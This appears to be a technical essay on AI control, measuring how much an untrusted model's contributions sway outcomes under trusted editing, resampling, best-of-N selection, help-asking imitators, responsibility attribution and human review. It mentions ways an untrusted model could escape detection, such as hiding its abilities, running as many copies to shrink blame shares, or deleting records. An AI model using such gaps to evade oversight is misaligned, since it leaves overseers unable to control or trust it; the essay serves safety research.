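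Suppose a trusted editor grants a customer's refund 70% of the time if the draft recommends it, 20% of the time if the draft recommends refusing, and 40% of the time if the draft makes no recommendation. The largest gap between any two of these rates is 0.5, so η = 0.5. Suppose also that 90% of the untrusted model's drafts and 30% of the trusted model's drafts recommend a refund, and the rest recommend refusing. The distance between the two sets of drafts is 0.6. After editing, the customer gets a refund 65% of the time with the untrusted drafts and 35% of the time with the trusted ones, so editing halves the distance to 0.3.

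No choice of drafts can do better than that. For any two distributions P and Q over drafts, with edited results P′ and Q′,

TV(P′, Q′) ≤ η × TV(P, Q)

To see why, suppose we draw one draft from each distribution so that the two match as often as possible. They then differ in only a share TV(P, Q) of cases. The editor treats matching drafts alike, and the edited results of differing drafts are at most η apart, so the distance after editing is at most η · TV(P, Q). Since TV(P, Q) can't exceed 1, η also caps available influence, and nothing the untrusted model writes can change the probability of any outcome by more than η.

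The same coefficient limits the fraction of KL divergence that remains, as Raginsky (2014) explains in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels*. KL divergence often shrinks more than total variation distance does. For example, an editor that randomly reverses a yes-or-no decision one time in ten multiplies total variation distance by 0.8 but KL divergence by at most 0.64 (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015, *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*).

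Editing may not shrink the maximum ratio at all. Suppose an editor replaces a random half of drafts with a standard apology and sends the rest unchanged. Its coefficient is 0.5. But if the untrusted model writes some harmful reply 50 times as often as the trusted model does, customers will still receive that reply 50 times as often, because editing halves the reply's frequency under both models.

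A system can be safe even with a high coefficient. An editor that passes every harmless draft unchanged and replaces every harmful one has a coefficient of 1, because the untrusted model still determines which harmless outcome occurs. A low coefficient also isn't always enough for safety, since η = 0.05 allows a 5% chance of disaster.

### Editing as partial deferral

Some editors work like random deferral in disguise. Whatever the draft recommends, the editor in the refund example grants a refund at least 20% of the time and refuses at least 30% of the time. We can therefore describe it as ignoring the draft in half of all cases, even if it reads every draft carefully. In general, add up, over all outcomes, the lowest probability that any draft gives to each:

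α = Σ over outcomes y of [min over drafts c of K(y | c)]

*Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (2023) explains that the Doeblin coefficient is the largest share of cases in which an equivalent editor could discard the draft entirely. Raginsky shows that if a share α of the output doesn't depend on the input, every divergence of the kind he considers shrinks to at most 1 − α times its original size.

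The comparison doesn't always work. Suppose there are three options, and a contrary editor always rejects the one the draft recommends and picks one of the other two at random. Each option has probability zero under some draft, so α = 0 and no part of the editor's behaviour is independent of the draft, but η is only 0.5. η is therefore the better cap when overseers can calculate it. However, they can sometimes set α by design. If the editor doesn't receive the draft in 80% of cases, α is at least 0.8, and overseers don't need to test how the editor responds to strange drafts.

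When editors work in sequence and each sees only the previous version, their combined coefficient is at most the product of their individual coefficients. Two editors with coefficients of 0.5 therefore have a combined coefficient of at most 0.25. But a second opinion based on the same draft can increase the draft's influence. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the coefficient of a network by the probability that at least one route from the source to the outcome stays open, assuming that each step with coefficient η independently fails to pass anything on with probability 1 − η. If two editors with coefficients of 0.5 revise the same draft separately and a person reads both versions, that probability is 0.75.

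### Why counting changed words misleads

A draft's influence, and therefore the editor's independence, depends on what the editor would have done with a different draft. Counting the words the editor changed is easy because the logs already contain both versions, but the count reflects only one draft and one edited version.

An editor that translates every draft into French changes nearly every word but removes none of the draft's influence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) relies on the general fact that a one-to-one map leaves KL divergence unchanged, because the original can be recovered from the result. An editor might instead decide every refund on its own and change only the word "approve" or "refuse" where necessary. The draft then has no influence on the refund, although almost all of its text survives. An editor that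 ignores the draft might also write an identical reply by chance, and the draft would still have no influence.

If the outcome is the full edited text, the coefficient η is close to 1 unless the editor ignores the drafts, because two different drafts will almost never lead to exactly the same wording. η becomes informative for coarser outcomes, such as whether the customer gets a refund.

Ordinary logs are not enough to find η, because they usually contain one draft for each case, and drafts that recommend refunds tend to come from cases that deserve them. Overseers have to give the editor several different drafts of the same case and run it many times on each. Estimating one refund rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 385 runs. These runs are fairly safe, since nobody has to carry out the decisions, but they give only a lower bound on η. If an untried draft with a convincing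 forged receipt would lead to a refund 95% of the time, the true coefficient in the example is at least 0.75 rather than 0.5.

### Resampling: who generates and who chooses

With resampling, it matters a great deal which model writes the answers and which one picks among them. Suppose the trusted model draws eight answers and the untrusted model chooses one. It can choose D only if D is among the eight, which happens with probability

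1 − (1 − 0.001)⁸ ≈ 0.8%

The same reasoning applies to any group of outcomes. The chance that at least one of N draws falls in the group is at most N times the chance for a single draw, so choosing among the draws can't make the group more than N times as likely as it is under the trusted model. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) uses this limit. Like the cap on a quantilizer, it holds however the choice is made, whatever the chooser's motives.

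If the untrusted model generates the eight answers instead, at least one is harmful 34% of the time. Whether a harmful answer is selected then depends on the chooser.

| Who draws the answers | How the chooser behaves | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted model | Picks D whenever it can | 0.8% |
| Untrusted model | Picks at random | 5% |
| Untrusted model | Always mistakes D for the best answer | 34% |
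| Untrusted model | Always recognises and avoids D | About 4 in 100 billion |

The last row shows by far the best result, but only for the model's present behaviour. If the untrusted model answered D all eight times, even a perfect chooser would have to pick D unless it could reject the whole batch, whereas the limit in the top row would still hold. More draws also make a gullible chooser worse, because at least one of 100 untrusted draws is harmful 99.4% of the time.

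An untrusted model can have a lot of influence even when it only chooses among trusted answers. If it prefers D, then C, B and A, the outcomes are at a total variation distance of 0.64 from the trusted model's, compared with 0.5 when the untrusted model answers alone. Yet choosing causes less than a sixth of the harm that answering alone does. The chooser has a lot of control over common answers but very little over rare ones.

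This is also the arrangement's main drawback, because a brilliant answer that the trusted model gives once in a thousand draws will be missing from more than 99% of batches. Drawing more answers makes this less likely but weakens the cap. Block and Polyanskiy's analysis of rejection sampling implies that about 230 trusted draws would let a chooser reproduce the untrusted model's distribution at least 99% of the time. With that many draws, a chooser that picked D whenever it appeared would output it about 21% of the time.

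### The KL bound for best-of-N

Developers often use best-of-N selection to improve a model's answers: they draw N answers from the model, score them and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model satisfies

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

For eight draws the formula gives 1.20 nats, while the chooser that prefers D has a divergence of 1.08. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper limit, and sometimes a very loose one, although several earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers and the score prefers one of them, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the preferred answer every time. For a thousand draws the formula gives 5.9 nats, and it keeps growing as the number of draws increases.

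For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because no single text has a high probability. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With eight draws and δ equal to one in a million, that is about 0.0001 nats. So overseers who use the formula may greatly overestimate the influence of best-of-N selection on a simple outcome, such as a refund, but not on the whole text.

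Mroueh extends the result to other measures. With eight draws, total variation distance is at most 0.65, however the score ranks the answers. But neither this bound nor the KL bound protects well against rare harm. By itself, a KL cap of 1.20 nats would allow the probability of a harm to rise from a baseline of 0.1% to about 26%. Best-of-8 selection from the trusted model can't do this because it also limits the maximum ratio to 8.

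Overseers can get most of what they need here from logs, if the logs contain all N answers and not only the chosen one. If the trusted model wrote the answers, a random pick from the batch is a sample of what it would have answered alone. Comparing the chosen answer with the batch average therefore measures the chooser's influence on the answers without any extra runs. If the untrusted model wrote them, the batch is only a redraw test, which can't detect a habit that shows up in every answer. Overseers then have to run the trusted model on the same tasks. In either case, if the outcome depends on what people do after seeing the answer, overseers still won't know what effects the rejected answers would have had.

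### An imitator that asks for help

A model can also defer when it is unsure. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend as a baseline asks for help when plausible explanations of the trusted behaviour disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed this imitator and proved several guarantees for it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, the trusted person it imitates. Each model has a prior weight, and the imitator updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then ranks the models by weight and treats a model as a serious candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. (The designers choose this α, which is not the Doeblin coefficient.) If the true model of the demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays a serious candidate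 forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator adds at most θ times their own probability of each action, so the total is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. In any single decision, the imitator can't double the probability of a harmful action, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

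Over many decisions these factors multiply, so it matters how quickly the imitator stops asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

n × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

where n is the number of available actions. Because the sum is finite, requests for help must become rare. They also prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator.

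With four actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the limit on the sum is about 10²⁰. Over a thousand decisions, the guarantee for unlikely events is then informative only if the demonstrator's probability is below about 1 in 10 to the power of 200 million. These are worst cases, and the imitator did far better in a small simulation. It learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Starting with about half a million possible models, it queried the demonstrator around 487 times on average in 32,768 time steps, roughly three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. However, the true model was among those the imitator started with, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. Choosing α well also requires an estimate of w, and the paper offers no general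 method for making one.

Later work shows why some assumption of this kind is needed. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either constantly ask the mentor for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that would be learnable if there were no risk of catastrophe, both the algorithm's errors and its rate of asking can approach zero.

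*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards. In one example, an agent must choose between two unlabelled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can only guess. The paper's agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and its requests become rare. But progress may be very slow if situations differ in many ways. If they vary along ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall takes about four million times as many decisions.

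These guarantees all apply to specific algorithms. An untrusted model that decides for itself when to ask for help can choose not to ask, so overseers who want similar protection need a trigger for help requests that the model doesn't control.

Even with the imitator, the logs contain the demonstrator's choice only for decisions where the imitator asked for it. The imitator asks at random with a known probability, so overseers can estimate how the demonstrator would have behaved in similar cases by giving more weight to the answers the imitator was unlikely to request. This fails where all the serious candidates agree, because the imitator then never asks. If the candidates are all wrong in the same way, overseers will find out only by asking the demonstrator about some of the decisions the imitator was sure of.

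## Dividing responsibility for one outcome among several contributors

An outcome often depends on several models and people. Measuring each contributor's influence by changing only that contributor's part can make all of them look irrelevant, or make several look fully responsible for the same harm.

### Where subtraction misleads

Suppose an untrusted model and a trusted model review payments, and a fraudulent payment goes through. Each model either approved it or would have approved it if asked. The baseline action for each model is to refuse the payment. The outcome is 1 if the company pays and 0 if it doesn't.

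| How the company decides | Influence of the untrusted model's answer | Influence of the trusted model's answer | Influence of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays if either model approves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It pays only if both models approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It asks the trusted model only if the untrusted model refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When either approval is enough, the outcome is overdetermined. Reversing one approval changes nothing, so each model has an influence of 0, although reversing both would have stopped the payment. When the company needs both approvals, the harm is a joint failure. Reversing either approval would have stopped the payment, so each model has an influence of 1, and the total is 2 for a single payment. The last arrangement is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup that would have had the same effect. Both influences are 0, as in overdetermination,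 even though the trusted model never saw the payment.

For an overseer deciding which model to use, 0 is the right answer in the pre-emption case. The trusted model would have made the same mistake, so using it instead would have saved the company no money. But 0 does not mean that the untrusted model had no part in the payment.

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a simulation of a robot crossing the path of seven pedestrians. Its measure counts how many of a pedestrian's possible moves are ruled out by someone else's movement. The robot and one pedestrian blocked the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stood still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each had zero influence when measured alone, although as a pair they removed two moves. Measured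 alone, the robot restricted only three of the pedestrians, but the group measure showed that it helped to restrict all seven.

### Actual causes

The comparisons in the table are but-for tests, which ask whether the outcome would have happened without a given event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test for actual causes, the events that brought about one particular outcome. Roughly, as Chockler and Halpern explain in *Responsibility and Blame*, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances. In the overdetermined case, the payment would have depended on the untrusted model's approval if the trusted model had refused. The untrusted approval is therefore a cause, and so is the trusted one.

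Pre-emption needs a further condition. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw didn't break the bottle, although it would have if Suzy hadn't thrown. To exclude cases like his, Halpern and Pearl require that the event still produce the outcome in the changed circumstances (here, Suzy not throwing) when we hold any of the steps in between at their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit it. Similarly, a backup reviewer that never sent an approval didn't cause the payment.

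This works only if the causal model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. A coarser model that records only who threw treats the two children alike. To tell overdetermination from pre-emption, overseers therefore need logs of which AI models actually ran, not only of what each was set up to do.

Responsibility is also hard to divide when contributors react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add an antidote. The victim survives. The antidote is a cause of the survival under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because the victim would have died if the assassin had poisoned the coffee and it had contained no antidote. But the assassin would have done nothing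 if the bodyguard had not added the antidote, so the victim would have survived anyway.

The researchers' own definition counts an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the alternative scenario. They compared the definitions on a card game in which two teammates took 12 actions in total. In most of the games, Halpern and Pearl's definition mislabelled at least two actions by this standard. Correcting such errors in the results of that definition and the but-for test changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility. The largest change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

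### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern added a number. An event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. If the event isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. For any one vote to be decisive, five others would have to switch, making the result 6–5. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote in the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for those six voters. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

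In the payment example, each model's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if either approval is enough and 1 if the company needs both. In the pre-emption example, Suzy's degree depends on which alternatives we allow. It is 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, but Chockler and Halpern point out that this may be unreasonable because Billy has perfect aim. If we rule it out, we have to imagine that he doesn't throw. That counts as one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

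The formula also ignores how large or likely the changes are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the large voter may split the votes, one change (a 500–500 split) makes the small voter decisive, so the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the large voter must cast all 1,000 votes the same way, the small voter can never be decisive and has degree 0.

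A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition lets an analyst hold other circumstances at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, one vote in an 11–0 election is not a cause by itself, though any six votes together are. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, concludes that 1/(k + 1) no longer applies, because k counts changed circumstances and this version allows none. But an analyst can instead divide the number of an agent's actions in the joint cause by the total number of actions that would have to change, which again gives 1/6 for each vote.

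An agent can also lower its degree by being more harmful, which is a more serious problem for untrusted models. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) describe a poisoner whose policy is to poison the victim's water at one particular moment, which gives a degree of 1. If the policy is to poison the water at every opportunity, the degree falls to 1/2, because saving the victim would take a second change to the poisoner's own behaviour, and the formula counts this like a change to somebody else's. The paper fixes this by not counting such changes.

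Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which marksman has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This distinction is less useful for an untrusted model, because overseers can't be sure what the model expected.

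It is also unclear how well these formulas match ordinary judgement. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which no formal measure consistently agreed with people's judgements.

### The Shapley value

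The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total effect into shares. Let v(S) be the probability of harm if the contributors in group S act as they did and a baseline replaces everyone else. Starting with only baselines, we put the real contributors back one at a time and record how much each raises the probability of harm. A contributor's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders:

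φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the total number of contributors, |S| is the number of contributors in group S, and the sum runs over all groups that don't include contributor i.

The two models get 1/2 each whether the company needs both approvals or just one. The second model in the order completes the harm when both are needed, and the first does when one is enough. Each model comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half. The models also get 1/2 each in the pre-emption case, although the backup never acted, because v depends on what the backup would have done.

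Triantafyllou and colleagues use a theorem from 1985 which shows that the Shapley value is the only method with all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total effect.
- Symmetry: contributors that make the same difference get the same share.
- Null player: a contributor that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Contribution monotonicity: a share depends only on the differences its contributor makes, and never falls when these rise.

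Efficiency prevents double-counting in joint failures. Shah tested this on a synthetic run whose outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. They summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. That total implies each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

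If we redraw only one of the two steps and keep the other one bad, the outcome improves 70% of the time, whichever step we redraw. The separate effects therefore add up to 1.40. This exceeds 0.91 by 0.49, the probability that both steps would go right if redrawn (0.7 × 0.7). Those cases are counted twice because either step could have prevented the harm. Shah's single-step method would give a larger total of 1.61 (0.91 + 0.70), because redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one.

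The main disadvantage of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. A set of n contributors has 2ⁿ possible groups, so an exact calculation needs 32 versions of a five-agent system and about a million versions of a twenty-agent one. Shah samples the orders at random instead. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that changing one agent at a time is often an adequate substitute. In teams of four to six agents, this method ranked the agents in a similar order to Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

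Measuring influence by changing one agent at a time worked much worse on a set of simulated office tasks, where two agents had the same role and the second added nothing to what the first could do. Most agents had a measured influence near zero, and the correlation with Shapley rankings was only 0.10 to 0.50. Overdetermination is therefore a practical problem, at least in teams with redundant members.

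Like simple differences, shares depend on the baseline and on which outcome we measure. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the "specialist". Diagnostic accuracy fell slightly, but the team's score on medical ethics questions rose by 0.06, the largest improvement from replacing any single agent. A language model's predictions of how a team would do without some of its agents were too inaccurate to replace running the smaller team. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-like world, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success and the smaller team failed.

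### Effects through later decisions

An early contribution may affect the outcome mainly by changing what others do afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure this effect in their simulated sepsis case, where overriding the AI at step ten would have given an 82% chance of success.

To isolate the part of the effect that passes through decisions, the researchers keep the original treatment at step ten but make the clinician and the AI act afterward as they would have if the override had happened. The treatment then succeeds about 37.4% of the time. Letting the override affect the patient's state as well raises the success rate to 82%, so the state accounts for the other 44.6 percentage points. Thus 45.6% of the effect passes through the agents and 54.4% through the patient's state.

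The result depends on the order of these steps. One could instead keep all later decisions as they were and let only the patient's state respond to the override. The effect measured this way and the 37.4 points need not add up to 82, because a drug may help only if later treatment suits it.

Dividing the agents' part between the clinician and the AI raises the same difficulty. In a larger set of simulated failures, the effects through each separately could differ from their combined effect by as much as 95%, so the paper uses Shapley values here too. In the original case, more of the effect passes through the AI's later responses than through the clinician's. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's later responses might deserve 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it, leaving 26.5% for the part that passes through the AI. The clinician's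 part of the effect shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and fell to zero at complete trust.

This matters when an untrusted model supplies information that trusted models or people rely on later. Suppose an untrusted model summarises a customer's history on Monday, and a trusted model makes every decision about that customer for the rest of the week. Only the trusted model would appear in a list of who decided what. If an overseer substituted a different summary but kept the trusted model's recorded decisions, the summary would seem to have no influence, because it affects the outcome only through those decisions.

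Knowing the route can also help overseers choose a remedy. If most of a bad summary's effect passes through later decisions, letting the trusted model read the original records may help. If the untrusted model has already deleted those records, better decisions later in the week may come too late.

### What each contributor could have prevented

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) bases each agent's share of responsibility on what it could have done to avoid the harm. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second car 60%. To calculate v(S), the method keeps the actual behaviour of the cars in S and assumes that any other car does its best to prevent the crash.

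| Cars that keep their actual behaviour | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.60 |
| Second car only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64, and the second car's is ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both cars had braked. The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work.

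By the same logic, a capable untrusted model would tend to get more of the blame for a mistake than a weak trusted editor who could hardly have noticed it. This seems fair, but overseers would have to know how well the untrusted model could have done the task, and a model that hid its abilities would get too little blame. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) offers several other measures of causal responsibility, so even researchers using similar models have not settled on one measure.

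### Harm that no single agent causes

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a group of agents can behave in ways that none of its members does alone. Some failures therefore have no faulty agent, and any method that looks for one will miss the cause of these failures or blame an agent arbitrarily.

Sardianos and colleagues propose an index for detecting such cases. Let E(S) be the fall in the probability of harm if we disable the agents in group S and let the others respond. The index, which they call the synergy residual, is

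ρ = [E(all agents) − Σ E(each agent alone)] / E(all agents)

If a single agent causes all the harm and nobody else could have prevented it, ρ is 0. In the overdetermined payment, disabling either model alone doesn't stop the payment, so ρ is 1. In the joint failure, the separate effects add up to 2 and ρ is −1. A value near 1 suggests that the harm came from interchangeable agents, each of which looks harmless by itself.

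Nobody has calibrated the index, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour in mixed systems is unstudied. In such systems, ρ can miss some contributors. Suppose a payment needs the approval of agent C and of at least one of agents A and B, and all three approve. Disabling A or B alone has no effect, while disabling C prevents the payment. The separate effects add up to 1, so ρ is 0, the same as if C had acted alone. The Shapley values are 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, which shows that A and B were involved. A high ρ isn't proof of wrongdoing, because engineers often install redundant agents to make a system more reliable.

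### Whether overseers need a share of blame

There is a good argument that a fair share of blame is the wrong measure for safety. Suppose an editor misses 10% of harmful answers in the four-answer example, while a better editor would miss 1%. The table gives the probability that a harmful answer gets through.

| | Actual editor | Better editor |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted model | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Trusted model | 0.01% | 0.001% |

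The Shapley value assigns about 54% of the extra harm to the untrusted model and 46% to the editor. Yet replacing only the untrusted model would prevent 98% of that harm, and replacing only the editor would prevent 90%. An overseer who read the 54% as the benefit of replacing the untrusted model would badly underestimate that benefit.

Shares also shrink as the number of contributors grows. If ten agents must all act for some harm to happen, each gets a tenth of the blame, even though stopping any one of them would prevent the whole harm. Running an untrusted model as ten copies could therefore reduce each copy's share without making the model any safer. And blame concerns harm that has already happened, whereas overseers usually have to decide whether to use a model before anything goes wrong.

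Researchers don't agree on what makes a share of responsibility fair. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes that no method of dividing blame is best, because some of the properties people want in such a method conflict.

The argument for Shapley values is that they add up to the right total in cases where simple subtraction does not. An overseer who measured the effect of removing each contributor separately, then added up those effects, would count the jointly approved payment twice and miss the overdetermined one. Shapley values can also help a company decide which parts of a system to investigate first, particularly when several redundant agents made the same mistake and correcting any one of them alone would not change the outcome.

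Chockler and Halpern suggest also using the degree of responsibility for a good outcome to measure fault tolerance. If three checks would each have blocked a fraudulent payment, each has a degree of 1/3 for blocking it, and the company is still safe if any two of them fail. A check with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure, so overseers should avoid giving an untrusted model that role. But the measure doesn't account for how likely checks are to fail together, as when three copies of one model may all approve the same convincing forgery.

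To decide how far to rely on an untrusted model, it makes more sense to replace all of its contributions at once, including those of every copy, and let the other contributors respond. If two copies of the model approved the overdetermined payment, this test gives an influence of 1, whereas replacing one copy at a time gives 0. In the editor example, the test gives the full reduction from 0.5% to 0.01%. Overseers can still use shares afterwards to decide what to repair, but a small share is a poor reason to think a model is safe.

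## Influence on decisions that a person makes

In many systems, a person reads the untrusted model's contribution and then makes the final decision. That person may follow most of the model's advice despite having full authority to reject it, so the model can have more influence than its advisory role suggests.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) studied an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians could consult it about a patient and were free to ignore its advice. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. The clinicians seemed to have adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, although follow-up reviews found no harm to patients. These counts show that leaving the final decision to clinicians is a weak safeguard, but they don't measure the assistant's influence,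 because some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without it.

### The person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much of a decision comes from the person. In their notation, X is the person's action and Y is the machine's output (in earlier sections these letters stood for the context and the outcome). The person's share is

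H(X|Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, as before, so this is the fraction of the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once we know the machine's output. The share is 1 if knowing the output doesn't reduce that uncertainty at all, and 0 if we can predict the action perfectly from the output. We can call the rest the machine's share. It equals the mutual information between output and action divided by H(X).

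Suppose a machine recommends approving half of all loan applications, and an employee follows its recommendations 90% of the time. The employee's decision has 1 bit of uncertainty before we see the recommendation and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the employee's share of the influence is 47%. That seems high for someone who disagrees with the machine only one time in ten. Even an employee who follows 99% of recommendations has a share of 8%.

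A person can also take part in every decision and still have a share of zero. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) mentions a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The light determines every shot, even though the operator approves each one.

To compare the measure with real behaviour, Douer and Meyer had 60 students in Tel Aviv act as factory inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it stood for a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two ranges of length overlapped. A light also turned red if a machine classified the item as defective and green otherwise. The researchers set the students' accuracy by changing the overlap, and the machine's accuracy by changing how often the light was wrong. Working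 alone, a weak judge, whether student or machine, would be right about 69% of the time, and an accurate one about 87%. Every student worked with both a weak and an accurate machine.

The predicted shares in the table are those of a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the machine is.

| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
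| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students generally relied less on the better machine than they should have, and the gap was largest for the weak students. The weak students gave their own judgment almost half of the weight in the decision, when they should have given it about an eighth. Their sensitivity, a measure of how well someone can tell defective items from intact ones, was 2.0 with the machine's help, while the machine's own sensitivity was 2.3. They would have been right about 87% of the time, instead of about 84%, if they had ignored the rectangles and always followed the machine's light.

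So a larger human share can make decisions worse. The light in this experiment gave honest signals. The students' stubbornness would be useful if the machine's signals were meant to mislead them, but their share alone doesn't show which situation they are in.

The share also depends on how readily the machine raises an alarm. In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two machines with the same high sensitivity. One was set to avoid missing defects, so its light was red for about 80% of items, and only half of those were defective. The students' share was 85% with this machine and 43% with the other, so the machine that warned about most items had much less influence.

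### Agreement without influence

The measure understates a person's influence when the person and the machine agree for independent reasons. Suppose both examine the same cases and both are always right. Knowing the machine's answer then lets us predict the person's answer perfectly, so H(X|Y) is 0 and the person's share is 0. Yet every decision would stay the same if we switched the machine off, or if we made it give wrong answers that the person ignored.

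Douer and Meyer describe the measure as the person's *unique* contribution. Zero is defensible in that sense, because the person adds nothing that the machine doesn't already supply. But by the same reasoning the machine adds nothing unique either, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the person's share of 0 that the machine controlled the decision.

This problem also affects the laboratory results. If an accurate student never saw the accurate machine's light, the two would still agree about 78% of the time because both are usually right. The formula would then give the machine a 23% share, even though it had no influence. The machine's measured share with accurate students was 40%, so more than half of it could reflect shared accuracy. For weak students, the formula would give an unseen accurate machine a share of only about 6%. The measured share was 54%, so most of it probably does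 reflect influence.

The formula can also miss influence completely. Suppose a laboratory reports each test result as 0 or 1, and a machine displays a message showing the doctor whether 1 means "positive" or "negative" for that test. If all combinations are equally likely, the message by itself doesn't help us predict the doctor's diagnosis. The doctor's share is therefore 100%, although changing the message would reverse every diagnosis.

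*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives a different measure for single past events, which the original measure can't handle because it is an average. It compares what a rational person would believe given all the evidence with what they would believe from the machine's output alone and from their own observation alone. In one example, the machine's alarm by itself implies a 72% chance that something is wrong, while the person's observation implies about 1%. Together they imply 8%, which is much closer to the person's own view, so the person's share of responsibility is 79%. Ignoring the alarm was reasonable, even though the alarm turned out to be correct.

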